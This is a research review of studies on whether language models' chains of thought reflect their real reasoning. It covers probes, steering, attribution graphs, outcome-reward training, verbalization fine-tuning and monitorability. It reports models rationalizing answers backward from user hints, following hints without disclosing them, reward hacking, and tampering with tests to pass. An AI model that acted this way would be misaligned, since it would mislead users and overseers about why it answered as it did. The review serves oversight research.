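Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. Its probes were considerably worse than those for the other models on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC was still above 0.9. Steering along the probe directions had almost no more effect than steering along random ones, even on anachronisms, where the probe could predict the answer before the reasoning began. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write because reinforcement learning has trained them to use it. Alternatively, this method of steering may not work well on reasoning models.

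Other experiments suggest that whether a model decides before it reasons depends on the kind of decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how reasoning models decide whether to call a tool, an outside program such as a search engine. In some cases, a probe could predict the choice before the model wrote any reasoning. Steering changed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new choice instead of resisting it. Models may be able to judge from the request alone whether they need a tool, whereas solving a logic puzzle takes several steps.

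Researchers can also remove a direction instead of adding one. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction associated with the answer from models' activations. In a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases on one reasoning task. The effect peaked in the late layers, where the model is close to producing its output. Removing the direction there could disrupt the answer however the model had reached it, so the result is good evidence that the direction affects the answer but weak evidence that the model settled on its answer early.

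### Predicting whether a hint will change the answer

Cox and colleagues' probes predicted which answer a model would give, whereas Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict whether a hint would be responsible for the answer. The probes had to distinguish motivated responses, where the hint changed the answer, from aligned ones, where the model would have chosen the hinted option anyway. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested three small models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, using a more flexible type of probe that can detect patterns a single direction would miss.

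For comparison, GPT-5-nano read each full transcript and judged whether the hint had driven the answer. A probe applied before the reasoning began did about as well as GPT-5-nano. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better, by a wide margin for Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B and by a smaller one for Llama-3.1-8B.

The comparison favours the probes in two ways. The researchers trained them on hundreds or thousands of questions, with the same model, type of question and type of hint as in the test, while GPT-5-nano had only instructions. For the expert and metadata hints, the researchers also removed any chain of thought that contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", which makes sense for a study of hidden influence but excludes the cases that are easiest to detect by reading. The result shows that activations contain useful information that GPT-5-nano didn't get from the text,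 but not that a probe would beat a stronger reader or detect a kind of influence absent from its training data.

Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that a model may commit early to the hinted option and then write a justification. Their early probes fit this idea but could also succeed if the model made no early commitment. They tested every question with a hint for each option, so some hints matched the model's own answer, and those responses count as aligned. A probe could therefore separate aligned from motivated responses by detecting whether the model already found the hinted option convincing. This would show that the model disagreed with the hint, but not that it had decided to follow it.

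Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested the probes on a harder task that included resistant responses, in which the model kept its own answer despite the hint. The probes couldn't succeed just by detecting disagreement with the hint, because the model disagrees with it in both motivated and resistant cases. Before any reasoning, the AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82, which is clearly better than guessing. However, the probes might be detecting how unsure the model is, since a model that finds a question difficult is probably easier to sway. They leave open which features the probes use and whether those features cause the switch.

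### The hint fades and returns

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained another set of probes to identify which option the hint had suggested. At the end of the reasoning, the probes were more than 86% accurate for Qwen and Gemma in every setting, even though most of the chains of thought never mentioned the hint. They were also highly accurate when the model had rejected the hinted option, so they weren't just detecting the model's final answer.

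In one example, Mirtaheri and Belkin tracked a hint, given as an expert's suggestion, through Qwen's reasoning on general-knowledge questions. At layer 20, the probe identified the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, about 25% of the time in the middle (the rate expected by chance), and 95% of the time near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

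The high accuracy at the start is expected, because the model has just read the hint. The model may still be using the hint when accuracy drops in the middle, since it can look back at its prompt whenever it writes and doesn't need to keep the hint in its current activations. The rise near the end is more informative, because the hint returns to the activations when the model is about to choose. But the model may only be comparing the options again, including the one in the hint. To show that the hint affects the choice at that point, a researcher would have to remove it from the activations near the end and see whether the model went back to its original answer.

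### A derivation worked backwards

Attribution graphs can show more than a probe because they trace how one internal feature affects another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a replacement model that approximates Claude's activations using features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph links "Dallas" to "Texas", then links "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin".

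A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Claude, so the researchers tested it by changing the features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

They then asked Claude to work out a calculation that included the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. The user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and got 4. Claude wrote out a derivation in which the cosine was 0.8 and the next step was to multiply by 5, giving 4. The graph showed that Claude had gone in the opposite direction. It had started from the user's 4 and divided by 5 to find the intermediate value that it needed. (The actual cosine, in radians, is about 0.755.)

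Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved Claude away from writing 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's derivation consistently ended at the new suggestion. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Claude calculating the root directly. Claude always reached the correct answer to this problem, whatever the user suggested.

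This is the clearest example of motivated reasoning in any of these studies. The researchers traced a particular false number to the conclusion it was meant to support, whereas with a probe they would have had to infer that an early answer shaped the later reasoning. The written step may still have mattered, since Claude could use the 0.8 in it to reach 4. This is consistent with the mediation experiments, in which a hint influenced the answer partly through reasoning that never mentioned the hint.

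However, Lindsey and colleagues chose an artificial problem and already had a good idea of what they would find. They say that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The method also couldn't show why Claude used the user's answer. The example shows that a model can reason backwards from a suggestion, but it doesn't show how often models do so.

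### How Claude explained 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92. In another, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two pathways gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

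Claude's explanation is partly right, because Claude did combine the final digits. But the graph showed a rough estimate where Claude described carrying. The researchers also made a graph for the conversation in which they asked for the explanation and found the same features active, so Claude hadn't switched to the school method for that question.

Claude's mistake fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain their own behaviour much as they would a stranger's. Anyone asked how a stranger added 36 and 59 would probably describe carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. If so, we have no reason to expect its explanation to match its method.

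The comparison with split-brain patients is weaker, because the same network did the addition and explained it, and could in principle have used its activations from the addition in the explanation. Perhaps Claude never learned to do this, or can do it for some processes but not for addition. Morris and colleagues found that people accurately reported how much weight they gave to size or quality, so a single failure doesn't show that a model's explanations are always guesses.

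The researchers had also asked for a one-word answer, so Claude could not write out its working first. If it had written out the carrying steps, it might have used them, and the same explanation could have been true. The example is therefore better evidence about explanations that a user requests after an answer than about chains of thought that come before one.

### An early answer may be only a first guess

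Reasoning models do often start with an answer that they later abandon. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, made three reasoning models answer questions immediately, 64 times each, and compared the most common response with the answer the model gave after reasoning. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1:

| Questions | Correct immediately | Correct after reasoning |
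|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a word (asked in Chinese) | 55.8% | 99.2% |
| Logic puzzles | 29.4% | 54.0% |
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 3.3% | 76.7% |

On the competition problems, a probe that detected DeepSeek-R1's first guess would almost always have found a wrong answer that the model later replaced, so it would clearly be a mistake to call the reasoning post hoc just because a guess came first.

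The first guess can still affect the reasoning. The models wrote 21% to 43% more on these three sets of questions when their first guess was further from the final answer. For example, DeepSeek-R1 first guessed that "strawberry" contains two *r*s. It then spelled out the word and correctly counted three, but its reasoning then cast doubt on that count.

To test whether the guess caused the extra reasoning, Dang and colleagues trained a smaller model on false statements about letter counts that it had previously guessed well. The model then used 455 tokens of reasoning, compared with 356 for a version trained on false statements about other words, and its accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 89.5%. Training on false counts therefore changed some answers, but the model still usually answered correctly.

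*Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared probes' predictions with the answers models gave when forced to respond partway through their reasoning. It found that smaller models' reasoning was less "performative" on harder tasks than on easier ones. The comparison also shows how a probe can mislead. In distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probes got better at predicting the final answer as the reasoning continued, but the forced answers did not improve. The activations contained information about the final answer that the models weren't yet using.

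*Reasoning Theater* also checked whether a model's written second thoughts match changes in its internal activations. When DeepSeek-R1 answered general-knowledge questions, it was twice as likely to reconsider in writing after the probe's prediction shifted as at other times. This suggests that at least some of its second thoughts reflected a real change of mind. Results for other models and questions were mixed.

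A better way to find the point of commitment is to track which answer the model favours as it reasons. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of the final answer after each step of a reasoning model's chain. The models typically went through temporary guesses and then settled on a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps did not change the answer's probability. Stopping the reasoning once the answer had settled shortened chains by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance.

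A chain of thought can be genuine reasoning up to a certain step and post hoc after it. The later steps may check the answer or explain it to the reader, so they aren't necessarily rationalization.

When a model settles on an answer depends on the task. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studied calculations that involve carrying digits. Probes could detect information about the carries throughout the reasoning, but the answer the model would have given kept changing and usually became stable only near the end. The study counts a model as committed once the answer it would give is correct and stays correct at every later checkpoint, so it doesn't measure commitment to wrong answers. Those cases matter most for rationalization, because a model that settles early on a wrong answer may go on to defend it.

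*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a successful probe doesn't by itself show that the information affects the model's behaviour. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* recommends comparing a probe's prediction with the answer the model favours, checking whether that answer persists, and changing the activations to see the effect. No study described here applies all three checks to answers that a hint has changed.

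A researcher could start with Mirtaheri and Belkin's motivated responses, stopping the model after each step of its reasoning and asking for an answer. If the model chose the hinted option every time, its reasoning was probably post hoc. If it began with its original answer and switched partway through, the researcher could look at the step where it switched. That step might contain a slanted argument that changed the answer, or nothing that would justify the change.

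## How training creates or reduces rationalization

A model that settles on an answer early and then defends it must have learned to write the defence. Training could teach this in at least three ways. The training examples may contain reasoning that another model wrote backwards from a known answer. The scoring rule may reward the answer without assessing the reasoning. Training may also leave the model with a preference that conflicts with later instructions, leading it to reinterpret them.

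### Reasoning written backwards from the answer

Developers often have plenty of questions with good answers but few worked solutions. One cheap way to get them is to show a model both the question and the answer, ask it for reasoning that connects them, and train other models on the result. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that the model that wrote the reasoning could see the answer, but the model that learns from it will have to reason without one.

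They measured how much such reasoning depends on the visible answer at three levels:

- *Lexical.* This is the share of the answer's words that reappear in the reasoning. It leaves out words already in the question and gives rare words more weight.
- *Trajectory.* This is how much the answer helps to predict the next word of the reasoning. Suppose that four next words seem equally likely to a model that can't see the answer (an entropy of 2 bits), but only two seem likely to a model that can (1 bit). The difference is 1 bit, and the score averages such differences over five points in the text.
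- *Probabilistic.* This is how much the reasoning helps to predict the answer. If the answer carries 2 bits of surprise per word given only the question, and 1.5 bits given the question and the reasoning, the score is 0.25.

Any sound derivation makes its conclusion easier to predict, so a high probabilistic score isn't a fault in itself. The score is useful when compared with the score for reasoning written by a model that never saw the answer.

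Peng and colleagues told a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model not to reveal the answer it had been shown while it reasoned. They also tried a harsher version that threatened punishment "by the Almighty Ruler". As an alternative, they had the model first write a skeleton, a numbered plan in which each step has a label, such as "inference" or "evaluation", and a short description that leaves out results ("calculate the ratio", not "calculate 0.5"). The model then writes the full reasoning from the plan, with the answer still visible.

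The scores below are rescaled so that 50 is roughly typical of the four methods and lower scores mean less dependence on the answer:

| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Don't reveal the answer, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

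Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced word overlap but increased the answer's influence on the writing. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who are told not to think of a white bear and then can't stop thinking of one. The model may have to keep track of the answer to avoid giving it away.

The evidence that suppression backfires is thin. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the trajectory score barely moved, from 49.6 to 50.8. An earlier version of the research used a different measure for this level, and the increase largely disappeared when the researchers recalibrated it. They had good reason to replace that measure, which was strongly related to text length, but an effect that depends on the choice of measure isn't secure. Two language models that judged how answer-driven the reasoning looked disagreed about whether suppression made it slightly better or slightly worse.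 Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the white-bear explanation is untested. The safer conclusion is that telling a model to hide the answer doesn't make its reasoning independent of the answer. The skeleton helped on all three measures in both models.

Training on reasoning written backward from a known answer can coincide with a large loss of ability. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 70.0% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition before this training and 33.3% after it. When the training reasoning came from a teacher model trained to write skeletons, it solved 44.2%. Peng and colleagues attribute much of the loss to a confident style of reasoning that works only when the answer is already known. But the training questions also contained little advanced mathematics, and the competition results include no model trained on ordinary forward reasoning for the same questions.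 The researchers did make that comparison on general chat questions, where backward reasoning scored only slightly lower than a single forward attempt (44.0 versus 45.2).

The experiment measured how far the training examples depended on the answer and how well the trained models performed, but not whether those models rationalized more. It is plausible that they would, since they learned from text that presents a known answer as a discovery.

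### Rewards that look only at the answer

Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples of reasoning, because the model writes its own. But if the reward depends only on the final answer, a chain of thought that played no part in producing the answer gets the same reward as one that led to it.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with outcome rewards, separately on each of 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, and tracked how its chain of thought changed. They measured the chain's causal importance by cutting it off after each token, making the model answer, and comparing the probability of its final answer at that point with the probability after the whole chain. A score near 0 means the answer was settled before the reasoning began.

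They also measured sufficiency, which is whether a reader could work out the answer from the chain alone. After deleting the answer from the chain, they asked GPT-4o-mini to solve the problem once with the question and once without it. The chain counted as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer.

Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a task that involved rotating and cropping grids of numbers, the model's answers became more accurate while its chains of thought shrank to vague plans.

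The researchers also trained the same model to answer immediately, without reasoning. On the tasks where both measures had ended up low, this version was about 5 points more accurate on average than the one trained to reason. On the other tasks, the version trained to reason was 18 points more accurate. The model evidently didn't need its chain for the first group, and the reward didn't encourage it to keep the chain informative. This is post-hoc reasoning more than rationalization, since the experiment identified no hidden influence on the answers.

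Training on human approval also fails to ensure that explanations are accurate. A person who rates a reply can tell whether its reasons sound right, but usually not whether those reasons produced the answer. She may therefore rate a persuasive false explanation above a clumsy true one. Howe and Carroll cite a study by Williams and colleagues in which models trained to act unsafely gave motivated justifications when asked to explain themselves.

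Yu and colleagues found two ways to make chains of thought matter more to a model's answers. On eight tasks with very low scores, they first trained the model on reasoning written by o3-mini, a stronger model. Causal importance ended at about 0.4 with 64 of these examples and about 0.05 without them. The second way was to add causal importance or sufficiency to the reward, which raised both measures and kept accuracy about the same. A model could game the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its chain, but the gains remained when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question before scoring.

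Neither method would necessarily reduce the influence of a hint. In the cosine example, Claude worked backwards from the user's answer of 4, but its derivation would still count as sufficient because a reader can multiply 0.8 by 5 and get 4. The argument that a coin could travel along a sea of mercury would count as causally important if it affected the model's answer, even though a professor's opinion had prompted the argument. These rewards make a chain more useful to the model and its readers without requiring the model to disclose where its conclusion came from.

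### When training conflicts with instructions

Howe and Carroll studied what a model does when its instructions conflict with what training has rewarded. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct in five settings. In one, training rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, it rewarded recommending the safer of two options, the riskier one, the immediate payoff or the delayed one. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to each question, and the researchers trained it to favour the best over the worst.

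Researchers trained a model towards one behaviour, then gave it written principles that asked for the opposite and tested it on about 60 new questions per setting. The setting with immediate and delayed rewards shows rationalization without any harmful content. The model trained to prefer quick payoffs played down a principle about creating value, dismissing the later reward with "I may not even need it in a year". It also misread a principle about being helpful as support for the immediate payoff. A model trained to be cautious and told to take risks did much the same, as did a model trained to take risks and told to be cautious. The rationalization therefore doesn't depend on the model learning a particular kind of preference.

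Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read the principles, the question and the trained model's reasoning, then scored the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated) based on signs such as logical jumps and vague statements. In all five settings, scores rose during training as the model followed the principles less often.

One of the researchers checked the scores by rating 50 responses from the model trained on quick payoffs. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and differed by at most one point in 46. In one of the other four, one rater gave a 1 and the other a 5. This is good agreement, but both raters could see which option the reasoning favoured, and they may have judged an argument more harshly when the model broke its principles. Rising scores could then partly reflect increasing disobedience. The individual examples are less open to this objection, because readers can see in the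 text where the model misread a principle.

The prompt is another weakness, because in all the settings except harmful requests, Howe and Carroll asked the model what it believed the correct response was before asking it to work through the principles. They point out that the model had already read the principles when it gave its first answer, but it still had to give a justification after an answer. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, note that models that answer a question incorrectly before explaining tend to give incorrect reasoning, even when they can reason correctly if asked to explain first. When Howe and Carroll dropped the request for an initial answer, the model obeyed its principles more often on average, but obedience still declined with training in most settings, though less smoothly.

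The experiment used one small model and ran each condition once. Its training data also conflicted completely with the later principles, which is unlikely in a commercial model, and Howe and Carroll ask whether a conflict in 5% of the data would have a comparable effect. Still, the experiment shows that slanted reasoning can emerge without anyone rewarding it directly. Slanted reasoning can also mislead automated readers, since a small model sometimes rejected an answer shown alone but approved it with the reasoning attached.

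### Training the model to ignore the hint

Penalizing a model for the content of its chain of thought can teach it to hide bad reasoning instead of correcting it, as Baker and colleagues found in work cited by Howe and Carroll. In consistency training, the researcher records the model's response to a question without a hint, then trains the model to give that same response when the hint is present, which avoids having to judge the reasoning.

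In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared this method, which Chua and colleagues introduced, with a version that works on activations and trains the model to process the shared part of the prompt as if the hint weren't there. They tested both on four open-weight Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer.

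The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, resisted the user's suggestion 49% of the time before training and 64% of the time after activation training. When the researchers instead copied in the activations from the hint-free prompt, it resisted 86% of the time, which suggests that a larger gain was possible. Activation training and training on responses reduced sycophancy about equally well overall, and training on responses didn't lower accuracy on ordinary questions.

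These results show that training can remove much of an influence, and a model that isn't swayed by a hint has nothing to rationalize. But the test questions, although new, contained the same kind of hint as the training questions. Irpan and colleagues also ran Gemini with its thinking turned off, so their Gemini results aren't evidence about long chains of thought. Chua and colleagues used a harder test. They trained models on questions where the user suggested an answer, but also tested other influences, such as asking "Are you sure?" after an answer or having the model explain an answer it had already given.

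Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Training on responses cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%. The tests included both familiar and new jailbreaks, so some of the benefit probably transferred to the new ones. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful.

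Consistency training requires someone to decide which influences are irrelevant. A user's guess about a chemistry question may be irrelevant, but a professor's opinion on it is often good evidence, and a model trained to ignore both would lose that evidence. Irpan and colleagues warn that models might learn to ignore too much. The method also relies on a good response to the prompt without the hint. It would not by itself correct the bias on a question such as whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, where the question itself biases the model.

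### Training the model to admit the hint

Another approach leaves the influence in place and trains the model to report it. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) calls this verbalization fine-tuning. The model first trains on examples in which the reasoning acknowledges that a hint influenced it. It then goes through reinforcement learning that rewards wrong answers whenever a hint points to them, which gives it a strong incentive to follow hints.

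Siegel and Turpin describe how models behave without verbalization fine-tuning. When told that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A, the model learns that A earns the reward and argues for A without disclosing what it is doing. *Beyond the Black Box* (Siegel, 2025) reports that verbalization fine-tuning raised the disclosure rate from 11% to 94%. That is a much larger gain than Chen and colleagues got from rewarding correct answers alone, although the set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison.

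The reinforcement learning in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* used hints that the researchers had left out of the earlier training. The model therefore continued to disclose hints when they were new, which is better evidence of transfer than Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy tests provide. But the new hints were still cues in a prompt that pointed to a particular wrong answer. A model could learn to report hints from professors and answer keys without learning to report the influence of an applicant's religion or the order of two names, which don't look like hints.

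A model could also achieve a perfect disclosure rate by reflexively attributing its answer to the hint whenever one appears. A fair test would also count how often it does this when it would have given the same answer without the hint.

Removing an influence and admitting it can have opposite effects on the usual statistics. Suppose a hint points to a wrong answer on 1,000 questions (all the numbers are invented):

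| Model | Answers changed by the hint | Influence admitted | Influence not admitted | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| After consistency training | 60 | 6 | 54 | 10% |
| After disclosure training | 200 | 188 | 12 | 94% |

Consistency training lowers this model's acknowledgement rate, which makes the model look less honest, but it also cuts the number of unexplained wrong answers by more than half. The rate could realistically drop this way because the training targets are responses to prompts without a hint. These responses never mention a hint, so the model may learn not to mention hints that still affect it. Disclosure training leaves the fewest hidden influences but corrects none of the 200 wrong answers, so it helps only if someone reads the chain of thought and acts on it.

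Whether training should remove an influence on a model's answer or teach the model to disclose it depends on whether the influence is legitimate. An applicant's religion should not affect a loan decision even if the model discloses it, so training should remove that influence. But a model may be right to defer to a professor's opinion, and then the reader mainly needs to know that it did.

### Separate reports

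A developer could also train the model to write a separate report, after its answer, on what influenced that answer, and leave the chain of thought alone. If the reward for the report depended only on its accuracy, the model would get no extra reward for making the report support the answer. Howe and Carroll raise the related possibility that models might report problems with their own reasoning. They cite work by Betley and colleagues showing that sufficiently large models can describe tendencies they acquired in training, and ask whether such models can also describe the quality of their reasoning.

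Models' reports of what influenced their answers are hard to score. A trainer can reward accuracy only when she knows what influenced the answer, usually because she planted the influence. The model might then learn to search the prompt for anything resembling a planted hint, and its report would be a well-informed guess, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 may have been. To tell such a guess from a true report, a researcher would need influences that the prompt doesn't reveal, such as a preference trained into one copy of a model but not another. If both copies gave the same report about the same answer, at least one report would be wrong.

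## Whether more capable models rationalize less or more persuasively

Training can make a model less likely to follow a hint without making it more likely to admit following one, and greater capability might do the same. Whether more capable models rationalize less therefore depends on three rates:

- *Influence rate.* How often does an irrelevant factor, such as a hint or the order of two names, change the model's answer?
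- *Omission rate.* When it does, how often does the explanation leave it out? This is 100% minus the acknowledgement rate.
- *Acceptance rate.* When the explanation leaves it out, how often does a reader accept the answer?

Each rate covers only the cases that remain from the one before, so multiplying all three gives the share of answers that mislead a reader in this way. Here is an example with invented numbers, for 1,000 questions:

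| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant factor changes the answer | 300 (30%) | 100 (10%) |
| The explanation omits it | 150 of 300 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| The reader accepts the answer | 60 of 150 (40%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Readers misled, as a share of all answers | 6% | 3% |

The newer model rationalizes less often than the older one, but its rationalizations are more persuasive. Readers reject 90 of the older model's 150 rationalized answers and only 10 of the newer model's 40. The newer model therefore misleads readers half as often, 30 times rather than 60, but it would mislead them just as many times if people asked it twice as many questions.

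The acceptance rate can rise even if explanations get no more persuasive. When a model is usually right, readers have good reason to check it less, so they will miss more of its remaining errors.

The studies used different models, hints and readers, so their published rates can't be combined to fill in this table with real figures. The evidence on each rate has to be weighed separately.

### How often an irrelevant factor changes the answer

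A model that is confident in its answer is harder to sway. Position bias, for example, shows up mainly when a model rates two options nearly equal. On a fixed set of questions, a stronger model is usually unsure less often, so its influence rate should fall. In practice it may fall less, because people ask stronger models harder questions.

Some comparisons within a model family fit this. On Arcuschin and colleagues' pairs of reversed questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself far less often than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. These contradiction rates combine the influence and omission rates, because a pair counted only when the model's answers leaned in a direction that its reasons didn't explain.

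In other comparisons, larger models did worse. Young cites work by Perez and colleagues in which larger models were more sycophantic than smaller ones. In gender-bias experiments by Pearman and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model leaned further towards stereotypes than a 7-billion-parameter one on three of four question sets. Capability probably helps most where there is a correct answer the model can find. Knowing more about chemistry makes it easier for a model to reject a professor's wrong suggestion, but it gives the model no particular reason to resist a user's opinion on a moral dilemma, or a stereotype when the question doesn't contain enough information to answer.

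### How often the explanation leaves it out

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) contains the most direct comparison of model sizes. Hase and Potts added hints to general-knowledge questions. A second model then read each chain of thought and predicted what the first model would have answered without the hint. They kept only two options per question, so a changed answer always moved either to the hinted option or away from it.

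They scored the predictions with the G-mean, which combines two kinds of success:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

The second part penalizes a model for attributing its answer to a hint that had no effect. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B, which has nearly 60 times as many parameters, both scored 35%. If the reader raised no false alarms, a 35% score would mean it caught only about 12% of the influenced answers (0.35² ≈ 0.12). The middle-sized model, with 30 billion parameters, attributed its answers to hints more often than the largest one did, both when the hints had influenced it and when they hadn't.

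Hase and Potts then trained the models to write chains that made these predictions easier. The training rewarded a model for disclosing that a hint had changed its answer, and for not claiming this when the hint had made no difference. On kinds of hint not used in training, the largest model's score rose to 70% and the smallest model's to 61%. Larger models were evidently better at learning to disclose, even though they hadn't disclosed more before training.

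The training generalized poorly to hints against an option, such as a code comment marking it as incorrect. In a separate run with the largest model, training raised the score for hints in favour of an option from 34% to 72%, but raised the score for hints against an option only from 53% to 57%.

In two further within-family comparisons in Young's data, the larger or newer model acknowledged more of the hints that changed its answers. OLMo-3-7B acknowledged 56.9% and OLMo-3.1-32B 81.0%. In the Qwen family, the older QwQ-32B acknowledged 56.3% and the newer, slightly smaller Qwen3.5-27B 68.3%. These gaps are hard to interpret. The two OLMo models differ in version as well as size, and the smaller one's rate may be too low because the judge saw only part of its longer chains.

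Across all 12 of Young's models, family and training method predicted acknowledgement better than parameter count did. The models are few and differ in many ways at once, so this is only weak evidence about which part of training matters.

### Reasoning training and thinking time

A model can become more capable by getting larger, by learning to reason at length, or by spending more time on each question. Each of these changes may affect its explanations differently.

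Reasoning training seems to make models somewhat more faithful about their use of hints. Young describes an earlier test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though the test covered only sycophantic hints on one set of questions. The result is consistent with the modest gain that Yanda Chen and colleagues saw from reinforcement learning.

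When a model gets better at a task, its reasoning doesn't reliably become more monitorable, meaning more useful to a reader trying to identify what the model is doing. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only weak and inconsistent links between performance and monitorability. In a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, better performance in mathematics went with more monitorable reasoning, but the link was often negative in other subjects. In Qwen3-4B, the link was negative in mathematics and positive in programming.

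The broadest tests of thinking time come from OpenAI. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, gave a monitoring model, GPT-5 Thinking, the output of various models and asked it to detect particular properties of their behaviour. They used three kinds of test:

- They changed something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and checked whether the monitor could tell that the change had affected the answer.
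- They set problems with only a few possible solution methods and checked whether the monitor could find one of them in the reasoning behind a correct answer.
- They created situations in which the outcome gave the behaviour away. If a programming task is impossible and the model's code still passes every test, the model must have tampered with something.

Monitors that read only the chain of thought scored much higher than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. The score is the G-mean squared, so random guessing gets 0.25. Scores generally rose when a model thought for longer, and reinforcement learning didn't materially lower them.

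Hase and Potts got a less favourable result on a narrower test. When they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B, their reader became no better at spotting the influence of hints. The difference may come from the tests, since a model has to work through a solution method or a plan to tamper with a test, and more thinking gives it more room to write that work out. However long it thinks, it can follow a hint without working anything out.

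Chen and colleagues found that chains omitting a hint tended to be longer, but this doesn't contradict Guan's result either. A hard question can make a model both write more and rely more on a hint. Comparing long and short chains at one effort setting therefore doesn't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, whereas Guan and colleagues varied the effort on the same tests.

Guan and colleagues also found that a developer can often replace a large model run at low reasoning effort with a smaller one run at high effort, and get similar capability with more monitorable reasoning. They call the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". Two similarly capable systems can therefore differ in how easy their reasoning is to monitor, and the developer partly controls which one people use.

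### Easy questions for strong models

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their chains of thought, probably because stronger models can answer more questions without writing out their reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* found a similar pattern in distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. On general-knowledge questions, probes applied at the start of the reasoning predicted the final answer more accurately in larger models, although the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions barely differed.

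In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) tested models on a puzzle whose answer they couldn't already know. Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D, and the model must track them through a series of swaps, writing out the contents of every box after each swap. Each step has exactly one correct result. Without written steps, no model did better than chance once there were four or more swaps.

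Xin then replaced one line of the solution with a wrong arrangement and let the model continue. For example, if the boxes hold B, A, C, D and the next instruction is to swap boxes 3 and 4, the correct result is B, A, D, C. If Xin changes the line to C, A, B, D, a model that uses it will write C, A, D, B.

Xin tested 25 models from four families. The smallest Qwen3 models (0.6 billion parameters) followed the altered line through to the end 16–18% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter ones did so 97–100% of the time. The rate also rose with size in Gemma 3 and Llama 3. From 4 billion parameters upwards, Qwen3 models that had only been pretrained behaved almost the same as finished ones.

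Xin concludes that larger models depend more on their written steps, but the figures may mostly reflect fewer mistakes. A model counted as following the altered line only if it carried out every later swap correctly. A small model that relied on the line completely but made a mistake two swaps later would count as not following it. Xin partly allows for this by looking only at puzzles that the model had solved correctly up to the altered line. Size still made a difference, but small models could still make mistakes after that line. When the more capable models didn't follow the altered line, they mostly ended at some other wrong arrangement. No model returned to the correct one more than 6% of the time.

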